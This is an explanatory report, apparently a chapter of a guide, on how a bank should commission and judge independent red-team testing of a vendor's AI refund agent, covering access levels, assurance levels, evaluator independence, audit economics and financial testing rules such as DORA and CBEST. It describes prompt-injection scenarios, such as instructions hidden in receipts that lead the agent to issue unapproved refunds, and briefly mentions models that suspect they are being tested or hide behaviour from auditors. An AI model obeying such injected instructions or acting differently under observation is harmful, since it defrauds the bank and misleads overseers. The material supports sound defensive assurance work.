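The lowest rating is the scheme's most useful idea for red teaming. In an ordinary report, testers might mention in a footnote that they never got to use the refund tool, and still conclude that they found no critical flaws. Under this scheme, they would report the missing access as the result.

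Kim and colleagues piloted the prototype on a large firm's document-tagging tool, where they held four interviews, and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, where they held seven. They found that managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the firm was active in AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. An end-user of the housing system had no way to get concrete information about its effects on people. Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also reviewed the prototype. Most found it comprehensive and expected it to be usable, though one repeatedly called it too high-level and another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it.

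These results are encouraging for the interviews but provide little evidence about the rest. The researchers didn't examine either system's data, performance results or documentation, so an assessor who applied the scale strictly might have had to give both systems the lowest rating. The pilots also involved no adversarial testing. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that funded the work.

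### What a vendor can reasonably withhold

The vendor's best reason for keeping test details secret is that someone could misuse them. A transcript of Finding 3 contains a working method for stealing money, which might work on every other customer's agent until the vendor repairs them all. Repairs could take months if the weakness is in the underlying model. ISED warns that publishing full details of jailbreak tests would give the public step-by-step instructions.

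Trade secrets are the other main reason. The agent's instructions and the design of its filters may have taken years to develop, and the bank may also be talking to the vendor's competitors. Publishing the prompts can also make the test useless, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks nevertheless release their prompts so that others can reproduce the results.

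Most of these objections concern publication and are weaker when the report goes to one bank under a confidentiality agreement. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers or system owners. A bank that runs the agent can reasonably be counted in the last group, at least for findings about its own configuration.

The vendor can let the bank's specialist read the most sensitive transcripts in a secure room without taking copies. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show dangerous details to an independent body, which confirms in the report what it saw. They also accept examples with the dangerous parts blacked out. In a supervised rerun, the tester can keep the attack's wording hidden while the bank watches the ledger.

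The risk of misuse justifies withholding the wording of an attack, and perhaps delaying a description until the vendor has repaired the flaw. The report should still disclose the number of findings, their severity, the denominators and the retest results, because these would give a thief very little help. A vendor that refuses to disclose them is probably protecting its sales. The bank can ask for them in the contract and, if the vendor still refuses, record inadequate access and treat the agent as untested.

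## Who should carry out the test, and who should pay?

Even a full report is weak evidence if the testers lacked the skill to break the refund agent or had a reason not to try hard. The bank can choose among five kinds of tester.

| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | Know the agent best, but may share its designers' assumptions | Everything the vendor has | Weak, because bad results hurt sales | Low, since they are already on the payroll |
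| Bank's staff | Know refund fraud and the customers, but may never have attacked an AI system | The bank's own configuration, and rarely the vendor's filters | Separate from the vendor, though a manager may be impatient to launch | Staff time and training |
| Hired testers | Varies widely between firms and individuals | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Forty working days in the example plan, plus computing |
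| Public contest | Many people with different ideas | Usually a copy of the system, through its ordinary interface | Participants gain by succeeding, but the sponsor chooses the target | Prizes, hosting and checking the entries |
| Government institute | Strong on the most capable models and on national-security risks | Sometimes includes unreleased models | No product to sell, but needs developers' cooperation | Nothing for the bank, which can't order a test |

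Contests are good for discovering new attacks, because participants who win prizes for breaking a system have no reason to be lenient, but they are poor for estimating a success rate, because nobody knows how hard the unsuccessful participants tried. Government institutes have a good record of testing models. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. The British institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but it is unlikely to test an individual bank's refund agent.

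The bank can also combine testers. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* distinguishes generating facts about a system from analysing the evidence, and suggests the two jobs take very different skills. The vendor's staff could run most of the attacks and keep complete logs. An outside firm would then repeat a sample of those attacks, spend several days attacking the agent in its own way, and judge what all the evidence supports. This costs less than having outsiders do everything, and still includes some attacks the vendor didn't choose.

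### What the outsider is there to do

Vendors can use "independent assessment" to mean very different kinds of work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, describes three functions of third-party assessment: *confirmation*, *robustness* and *supplementation*.

Confirmation, in which the outsider checks the developer's own assessment, can take three forms. Replication means rerunning the developer's tests, usually those whose results were surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can reveal coding errors, biased scoring or results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. In a methodology review, the outsider considers whether the tests measure the right thing, such as whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. Such a review can't catch mistakes in running the tests. In a holistic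 review, the outsider examines the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion. It relies on documents, which describe the intended design and may not match the system in operation.

Outsiders brought in for robustness choose their own methods, which include adversarial testing. Those brought in for supplementation add specialist knowledge or staff to the developer's team. An outside fraud expert who writes attacks for the vendor's red team may greatly improve the test, but it is still a first-party test if the vendor directs the work.

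The bank mainly needs robustness, with some replication to check that the vendor's figures are right. A firm that only reran the vendor's 300 attacks could confirm that they all failed without noticing that none used a receipt. The Frontier Model Forum presents its account as a description of its members' practices, not a standard. Under those practices, the developer decides when to call in outsiders and how deeply they may look.

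### How access changes what testers can find

Brundage and colleagues sort access into four types. Grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, white-box access includes both, and outside-the-box access is separate. The last column applies their scheme to the refund agent.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester could find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Attacks that work, but often not why the others failed |
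| Grey-box | Also sees some of the inner workings, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities of its possible outputs | Attacks that nearly worked, and signs that the model suspects a test |
| White-box | Also has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and all its internal activity | Attacks that a program can calculate from the weights, and perhaps hidden behaviour that no prompt has yet triggered |
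| Outside-the-box | Source code, logs, training data, internal documents, or a version without safeguards | Excessive permissions, past incidents, and what would happen if the safeguards failed |

Grey-box access saves time when it lets testers read the agent's output probabilities. Suppose one wording of an attack has a one in a million chance of making the agent start an unapproved payment, and another has a one in 50 chance. A black-box tester who tries each wording once will probably see two refusals, while a tester who can read the probabilities knows at once to develop the second. An attacker who repeated that wording 50 times would have about a 64% chance of success.

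The bank may not be able to get white-box access, because the vendor bought the model from another company and probably doesn't have the weights either. Outside-the-box access is probably more useful for this product anyway. Testers could read the payment system's source code for an hour and find that it never checks for staff approval, which might otherwise take them days of attacks to discover.

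Access can also be worse in practice than it sounds. Brundage and colleagues list very low query limits, model updates in the middle of a test, and providers that switch to weaker models without notice when demand is high. Some developers won't promise not to train on the test prompts, which could spoil later tests. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes the entire method. So the contract should specify the number of queries per day as well as the type of access.

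Testers can protect the developer's secrets by working on monitored computers at its offices, or in a secure environment that also prevents the developer from watching the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides in this way, but as of January 2026 they had used it only on small systems that were not in production.

Access to the underlying models is improving. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draft EU rules would let the Commission's evaluators examine a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and have any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it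 may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research does such evaluations, so it has an interest in how the companies carry out the commitment. The bank would benefit only indirectly, through a better-tested model.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with more access and time can take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on this basis for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI.

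| Level | Time and access | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off, output probabilities, written reasoning and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and basic failures in safeguards | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
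| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months. Grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, and interviews across departments | Negligence, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Collusion between several parties, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
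| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor monitors the company's activities continuously, and at AAL-4, several unconnected audit teams verify the results independently. The independence rules also get stricter. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosures of conflicts of interest, AAL-2 adds limits on moving between companies and their auditors, and AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pays.

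The levels describe the auditor's confidence, not the system's safety. An auditor could conclude with high confidence, after an AAL-3 audit, that a company's safeguards are very poor. So if a vendor says that a developer "completed an AAL-2 audit" of the underlying model, the bank still needs to ask what the auditor concluded.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000–600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. A bank could hardly justify paying even for AAL-1 to protect £100 refunds. It would do better to ask for the developer's audit of the model, which can serve thousands of buyers, and pay only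 for a test of the agent built on it.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

An auditor with excellent access may still have reasons to please the company. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluation. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum.

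Under AEF-1, the company providing the system must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Payment can't depend on the results, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues also cite AEF-1 for the principle that evaluators choose their own methods and decide what counts as success or failure. A bank could copy these conditions into a contract for a red-team test with little change.

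Uptake of the standard has been narrow so far. The AI Evaluator Forum's September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), cites work by Transluce, METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced models) and SecureBio (which assesses biological risks) as early examples of adoption. All three are founding members of the Forum. Adoption by evaluators that did not help write the standard would be better evidence that it works as a general rule.

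The standard also has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the checklist covers whether staff work for the company or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but not jobs they recently left, past consulting or pending job offers. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In a METR assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure section for this, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them.

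Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but not by its rivals. The example is Goodfire, an interpretability company that OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require only disclosure. Bak-Coleman doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or that any of these ties changed a finding. But a standard for independence should cover such ties even when no one has shown that they caused harm.

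The Forum's letter is stricter in some respects. It says no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, which would rule out ownership by a rival, and that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. It also asks for funding that continues after unflattering findings. However, the letter is an appeal to companies and isn't binding.

At a smaller scale, UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes terms that would suit the bank. Its assessors fix the clinical scenarios and scoring criteria before seeing an AI system's outputs. The applicant pays a fee that doesn't depend on the findings. The applicant may correct facts but has no control over the ratings.

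### Evidence from factory audits and website seals

Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the vendor can hire a different tester next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

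About half the plants kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed rate high enough to cover a proper audit. Engineers then rechecked a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when the true share was about 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical variation between plants), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under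 the new one, so accurate reporting depended on the terms of the job as well as the auditor's honesty. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the rechecks.

A lax certifier can also attract untrustworthy applicants. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Edelman studied seals that websites displayed to show they were trustworthy. Using a security company's ratings of site safety, he found that about 5.4% of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of tested sites overall. TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, so a bad site could get the seal almost as easily as a good one and had more to gain from it. This is *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the applicants that a buyer would most want to avoid. Sites with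 a Better Business Bureau seal, which was harder to get, did not show the same pattern. The study doesn't show that the TRUSTe seal made any site worse.

### How far the results apply to AI testing

AI vendors have the same incentives as the Gujarat plants. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. The trust-seal study suggests that cheap badges such as "red-team tested" may appeal most to vendors with weak agents. Those vendors will prefer the least thorough tester.

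However, AI tests are harder to recheck. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and check whether the auditor's reading was plausible. The bank can easily confirm a successful attack by looking at the ledger, but it can't easily confirm a clean report. If another firm successfully attacks the agent a week later, the original testers may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky.

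Planted flaws would help tell these apart. The bank could have a separate firm put five known weaknesses into the test copy without telling the testers. A team that normally finds 80% of such flaws would find at most one of the five less than 1% of the time, so a result that poor would show that the team was weak or not trying. The bank could also pay a bonus for each planted flaw the testers found, as the researchers in Gujarat paid for accuracy. It would have to remove the flaws before launch.

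The plants in Gujarat also cut pollution because audits were compulsory and a regulator received the reports. An AI vendor with a bad report can usually keep it private and commission another. Changing who pays for AI tests would therefore help less than it did in Gujarat, unless the buyer also learns about every test, including any the vendor abandoned.

### Who else could pay?

The international assurance standard ISAE 3000 allows a regulator or another outside party, as well as the company under examination, to commission an assurance engagement, as BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains. The Federation of American Scientists wants a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier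 Model Forum would help start. A common fund would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, but they could still fear offending the industry as a whole.

Central assignment also has drawbacks. Somebody has to run the pool, set fees and settle disputes, and launches may have to wait. Random assignment works best when auditors are interchangeable, but few AI red teams have the right skills, so a draw might send a biosecurity specialist to test the refund agent. Changing testers each time also exposes the vendor's secrets to more people and requires each team to learn the product from scratch. Brundage and colleagues want alternatives to payment by the audited company, but they recommend no particular model because the evidence is so limited.

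The bank can get much of the benefit without a national scheme. It could approve three competent firms, pick one at random, pay it a fixed fee and recover the fee by negotiating a lower price with the vendor. The bank's risk department should hire the firm, since a manager who has promised to launch the agent by spring may want a clean report as much as the vendor does.

### Reputation, liability and insurance

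Defenders of vendor-paid testing reply that testers have their own reasons to be careful. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that well-known experts who work under their own names are harder to pressure because they have reputations to protect. That seems plausible for conspicuous failures, and named testers are better than anonymous ones. But a tester may be known to the public as thorough and to vendors as easy to work with, and vendors do the hiring. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's best-known accounting firms when it audited Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a hostile audit would have put both fees at risk.

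Testers could be more careful if a bank could sue them for missing an obvious flaw. But the contract may cap the damages, and a tester that promised only ten days of attacks can say it did what it promised. If the vendor hired the tester, the bank may have no contract with the tester at all. The bank can ask the tester to state in writing that the bank may rely on the report, and to carry enough professional insurance to cover a claim.

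An insurer that covers bad refunds has a better incentive than the vendor, because it loses money when a tester overlooks a weakness. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the insurer and certifier AIUC, think insurers could be well suited to pay for audits. But the incentive only covers losses the insurer would have to pay. An insurer with a £1 million cap has little financial reason to distinguish a £2 million loss from a £20 million one, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

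These restraints probably help, and they don't conflict with having the buyer choose the tester. They are a weaker reason to let the vendor choose, because the auditors in Gujarat already needed official recognition and most of the violations still went unreported.

### Does accreditation show that testers are competent?

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would give the bank some evidence about a laboratory's skill. Assessors check whether its staff are competent, whether it has validated its methods and keeps proper records, and how it estimates uncertainty and protects its impartiality. They also look at how its results compare with those of other laboratories. For a red team, validation could mean showing that its methods find known weaknesses in deliberately flawed agents. The laboratory would also have to explain how much its attack success rates might vary if it repeated the test.

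ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, suits improvised attacks better. Its 2012 edition also sorts inspection bodies by how independent they are of what they inspect.

AI red teams with either accreditation appear to be rare. Brundage and colleagues, in their call for an accreditation programme, and the Federation of American Scientists, in its proposal, both treat accreditation for AI evaluators as still to be built. The European Commission's AI Office is still working out what to expect, and has published a workshop report on requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of the most capable models.

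Vendors and testers may offer other documents that sound similar. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) contains an outside auditor's opinion on the security controls of the platform where METR runs evaluations. The opinion helps a developer decide whether to trust METR with confidential material, but it does not assess whether METR's tests would find a dangerous flaw. A laboratory may also hold an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers only conventional software.

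The bank should ask for the firm's *schedule of accreditation*, which lists the tests its accreditation covers. If the list doesn't include attacks on AI systems, the bank has to rely on the firm's record of attacking other agents and finding planted flaws. The bank should also name the individual testers in the contract, because a firm may put forward its best people to win the work and then assign it to its newest.

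## How does finance handle third-party testing of vendors and AI?

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to UK financial firms (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

Financial regulators have rules on whether a bank's models are sound and how it controls its suppliers. They also require large banks to pay skilled attackers to try to break into their live systems. Regulators began writing these rules long before banks bought AI agents, and wrote most of them with other technology in mind, so the bank with the refund agent has to work out which parts apply. Suppose it also has subsidiaries in the United States and the European Union.

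### Independent validation of models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. For fifteen years it was the main American guidance on how banks should check their models.

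Its central idea was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get them addressed. They need the right incentives, competence and influence. For example, a validator lacks the right incentives if their bonus depends on the model's launch, and lacks influence if nobody has to respond to their reports.

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. The validator assessed the model's *conceptual soundness* by examining its design, assumptions and data. *Ongoing monitoring* checked that the model still worked as products and customers changed, partly by comparing it with other models. *Outcomes analysis* compared the model's predictions with what happened, such as expected loan defaults with actual ones. Validators were supposed to be people who neither built nor used the model. Developers could do some of the validation work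 as long as an independent person reviewed it critically.

A validator could still work for the same bank, and usually did. When the bank's own employees validate a vendor's model, the check is a second-party assessment in ISO/IEC terms.

SR 11-7 also covered vendor models. Banks were to obtain evidence of the model's design and purpose, its test results and its known limitations. Because vendors rarely reveal their code, banks were to rely more on benchmarking and on *sensitivity analysis*, in which the validator changes the inputs and checks how the output changes. Banks were also to monitor the model's results on their own customers and plan for losing the vendor.

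These are good practices for buying AI, but none of them requires adversarial testing. Sensitivity analysis comes closest. A validator might raise and lower a borrower's income in steps to see whether the credit score changes sensibly, whereas a fraudster will keep altering a false payslip until the loan is approved.

### The 2026 revision in the United States

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management. The OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Vendors may cite the two as if they were separate guidance. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet on model risk management and its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

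The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. They also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI remains in scope, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance therefore covers the American subsidiary's machine-learning model for credit scores but not an agent that can pay out money after reading a stranger's receipt.

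The exclusion is understandable because outcomes analysis suits a model that predicts a default rate, and there is no comparable number to check when an agent writes a reply. But the agencies removed the old text without replacing it for these systems. They plan a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Davis Polk, a law firm, told clients that principles on AI would come in future guidance. That goes further than the OCC's bulletin, since agencies use a request for information only to ask the public questions.

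Even for models in scope, the OCC states that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Sullivan & Cromwell list a new $30 billion asset threshold among the main changes, but the OCC says only that it expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks above that size and that it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models.

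The guidance still covers vendor products, including their validation. According to the *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* by the consultancy Management Solutions, the agencies kept the three parts of validation and raised their expectations for vendor oversight, but became more flexible about organisational independence. That flexibility may help a small bank where only two people understand the models. It also makes "independently validated" less informative, so a buyer who sees the phrase should ask who the validator reported to.

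American Banker criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI. It also cited research by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. The growth rate is probably so high because there were very few cases in 2021, but the gaps in cover are a good reason for a bank not to wait for the regulators.

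The British parent bank may face stricter expectations. Since May 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied to banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models. The principles define a model as producing quantitative or qualitative output, so a language model fits the definition much more easily. The parent might therefore have to validate the refund agent independently, even though its American subsidiary could leave the same agent out of its model-risk programme.

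### Rules about suppliers

The exclusion doesn't free the American subsidiary from overseeing the vendor. In June 2023 the same three agencies issued guidance on third-party relationships, which applies whatever technology the vendor sells. It covers planning, due diligence, contracting, monitoring and termination, and the bank remains responsible throughout.

During due diligence, the bank can use outside audit reports and certificates, such as a SOC 2 report on the vendor's controls, but it has to consider whether they cover the service it is buying. If it can't get the information it wants, it can look for other evidence, add controls or choose another supplier. Banks may share due diligence or negotiate as a group, though each must still reach its own decision. The agencies don't require anyone to do adversarial testing of the product.

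The US Treasury backed a more specific framework in February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms, adapted NIST's general AI framework for finance and divided it into 230 control objectives. Which objectives apply to a firm depends on its answers to a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework gives a bank a useful checklist for its own organisation, but it is voluntary, and a bank can document a control over prompt injection without knowing how often prompt injection succeeds.

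Singapore's approach applies more directly to the refund agent. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, and Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026) reported the final version on 7 October. The proposal covered generative AI and agents, and asked firms to keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Firms can vary their approach in proportion to their risks.

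The Singapore authority's guidelines aren't law, but the authority can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm's risk. American examiners have said they won't criticise a bank for ignoring the model-risk guidance. Two non-binding documents can therefore put quite different amounts of pressure on a bank and its vendors.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

Unlike the rules described so far, threat-led penetration testing requires a bank to hire testers who imitate real attackers against its live systems, using intelligence about that bank. The European Central Bank published a common framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and national authorities adopted it voluntarily. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made the tests compulsory for selected firms. The central bank then revised TIBER-EU to match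 DORA, so banks can use it as a guide to meeting the requirement.

| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | An authority notifies a firm that it must carry out a test | Normally at least every three years, though the authority can change the interval |
| Preparation | A small *control team* inside the firm plans the test in secret and proposes which critical functions to include | First documents within three months of the notice, and the scope within six |
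| Intelligence | An outside provider studies who might attack the firm and how, and the control team chooses at least three scenarios | Before the attack |
| Live attack | The red team attacks live systems, and the firm's defenders (the *blue team*) don't know about the test | At least 12 weeks |
| Joint review | Both teams write reports, replay the attack and try out other moves together, which testers call *purple teaming* | Red team's report within four weeks of the attack's end, and the rest within ten |
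| Repair plan | The firm reports its main findings, explains their causes and sets out who will fix what by when | Within eight weeks of the authority accepting the teams' reports |
| Attestation | The authority confirms that the firm carried out the test as the rules require | After it has received the documents |

The selection criteria cover firms whose failure would spread through the financial system. These firms include banks that regulators consider systemically important, payment institutions that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm that meets the criteria or add one that doesn't.

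The intelligence provider might report that a criminal group has been impersonating staff at similar banks to get new passwords from their help desks. One scenario would then follow that group's methods from the first phone call to an attempted payment. At most one of the chosen scenarios may be based on a hypothetical future threat instead of current intelligence.

During the attack, the red team reports to the control team and the authority's test managers every week. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a *leg-up*, such as a login to an internal computer. Without this help, the red team might spend all 12 weeks on one strong outer defence, and the bank would learn nothing about what an intruder could do once inside. The control team can also pause the test if the attack threatens real customers.

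In the joint review, the defenders finally learn what happened by going through the attack step by step with the red team and comparing its records with their own alarms. An AI vendor's red team could easily copy this. The people who run the bank's monitoring would replay the successful receipt attacks with the testers and see which log entries should have triggered an alert.

The attestation confirms that the test met the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can recognise the test and avoid asking for another. A bank can receive one whether the testers reached every target or were stopped at the first step, so a supplier's attestation doesn't show its customers how well it resists attack. The findings and the repair plan would be much more informative, but firms guard them closely because they describe how to break in.

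### Who may attack the bank

DORA requires testers to have a good reputation and proven skills in threat intelligence and red teaming. They must also be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct, and carry insurance that covers their misconduct and negligence. Under the detailed rules, an outside red team needs at least five references from earlier assignments, a leader with at least five years' experience, and at least two other members with two years each.

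A firm can use its own staff as the red team if the authority approves, but it must use external testers for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly may use only external testers. An internal team needs a leader and at least two others who have worked for the firm or its group for a year. The threat intelligence provider must always be external, which keeps staff from choosing only the threats they know how to stop.

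These rules come closer than the AI standards to setting a minimum level of effort. Because of the 12-week and experience requirements, a bank can't count a brief test by inexperienced testers as a threat-led test. The rules don't specify a number of attempts, which is reasonable when each attempt may take a month to prepare.

The test must include suppliers that support the chosen functions, and the bank's contract with them must require their cooperation. If a supplier has many other customers, an attack on a shared system might disrupt one that never agreed to the test, such as a hospital, or expose its data. In such cases, DORA allows a *pooled test*, which one bank directs on behalf of several. The supplier can hire the external testers itself, and the result counts for every participating bank.

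Pooled testing would suit a model developer that supplies hundreds of banks. Testers would need to attack its login systems and servers only once, and the banks together could afford a better team. But a pooled test would cover only what the banks share, so each bank would still need to test its own configuration.

### CBEST and what its testers found

Britain started earlier, when the Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014. CBEST follows much the same sequence of preparation, intelligence, live attack and repair. The regulators choose the firms and agree the scope with them, but no law sets a three-year interval. Both the intelligence provider and the testers must be outside companies with CBEST accreditation, so a British bank can't use its own staff for the attack, although some EU firms can.

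The regulators publish the main lessons from groups of recent tests. The weaknesses in their 2024 and 2025 reports were mostly familiar. Testers found weak passwords, insecurely stored credentials, accounts with more access than their owners needed, badly configured or unpatched systems, and networks with too few internal barriers. Monitoring failed to detect intruders, and testers talked staff into helping them. The regulators advised firms to fix the underlying causes as well as the individual faults.

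The published reports are useful evidence of what goes wrong at firms with large security budgets, and other firms can check for the same faults. The reports omit firms' names and success rates, so readers can't use them to compare banks or tell whether a supplier was the weak point.

The findings also apply indirectly to AI. A bank that gives its staff too much access will probably give the refund agent too much as well, and its monitoring may detect a misbehaving agent no better than it detects an intruder.

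### Do these tests cover AI?

DORA defines a threat-led test by the functions it covers, not by the technology. If the EU subsidiary's refund agent supports a critical or important function, testers are already allowed to attack it. The control team could choose a scenario in which criminals hide instructions in receipts. If intelligence providers hadn't yet seen criminals do this, the team could use the one scenario that the rules allow for a future threat.

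A test that includes the agent may still reveal little about it. The red team will take whatever route gets it to the money. If it gets a payment clerk's password in the second week, it may never send the agent a message. The final report could then truthfully list the agent as in scope but contain no evidence about the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Before relying on such a report, the bank should ask how many times the testers attacked the agent.

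Threat-led tests are also infrequent. If the vendor updates the agent every quarter, a bank that has a threat-led test every three years would run about a dozen versions between tests. And a red team trying to stay hidden can't make 300 attempts on a customer-service agent without looking suspicious. So a threat-led test can't replace the repeated attacks in the bank's test plan, but it can show whether the bank's staff would notice an attack and stop it, which the plan tests badly.

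In its June 2026 consultation, the FSB wrote that there "might be potential" to incorporate AI scenarios and tools into threat-led tests in future, and that the ethical, legal and practical implications need further work. AI tools would help the red team attack, while AI scenarios could involve either criminals who use AI or criminals who attack AI systems. A bank could include any one of these in a test without the others.

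In the FSB's only detailed example of an AI scenario, a criminal uses generative and agentic AI to get past a firm's controls and create staff accounts, then steals data and makes unauthorised payments. The Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, a British forum of firms and authorities, added the scenario to its library in 2026. Rehearsing it would prepare a bank for faster criminals, but wouldn't test whether a customer can persuade the bank's own AI agent to issue a £5,000 refund.

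The practical obstacles also differ. A red team that runs an autonomous agent in a bank's live network has to be sure the agent will stop when told to, or the test could cause a real incident. Attacking the bank's own agent is less risky if the testers use their own accounts and small payments, but it may require the model developer's permission.

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT, the revisions added considerations about agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. DIGIT doesn't mention any change on threat-led testing, so banks should probably still treat the FSB's position as encouragement to explore such testing.

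### The FSB's practices on testing and suppliers

Other parts of the FSB's consultation are more definite about adversarial testing. They list red teaming as a way to monitor an AI system before and after launch. They also recommend it for testing agents, including how they behave with other agents, and for checking whether controls against prompt injection work. In one example, an institution bars an agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to persuade it to exceed its limits.

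The refund agent would also fall under the FSB's suggestions for agents that handle money, which include human approval above a set value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction. These controls make the agent safer and the test results easier to interpret. If a clerk has to release each payment, the testers can count the agent's bad requests separately from the clerk's bad approvals.

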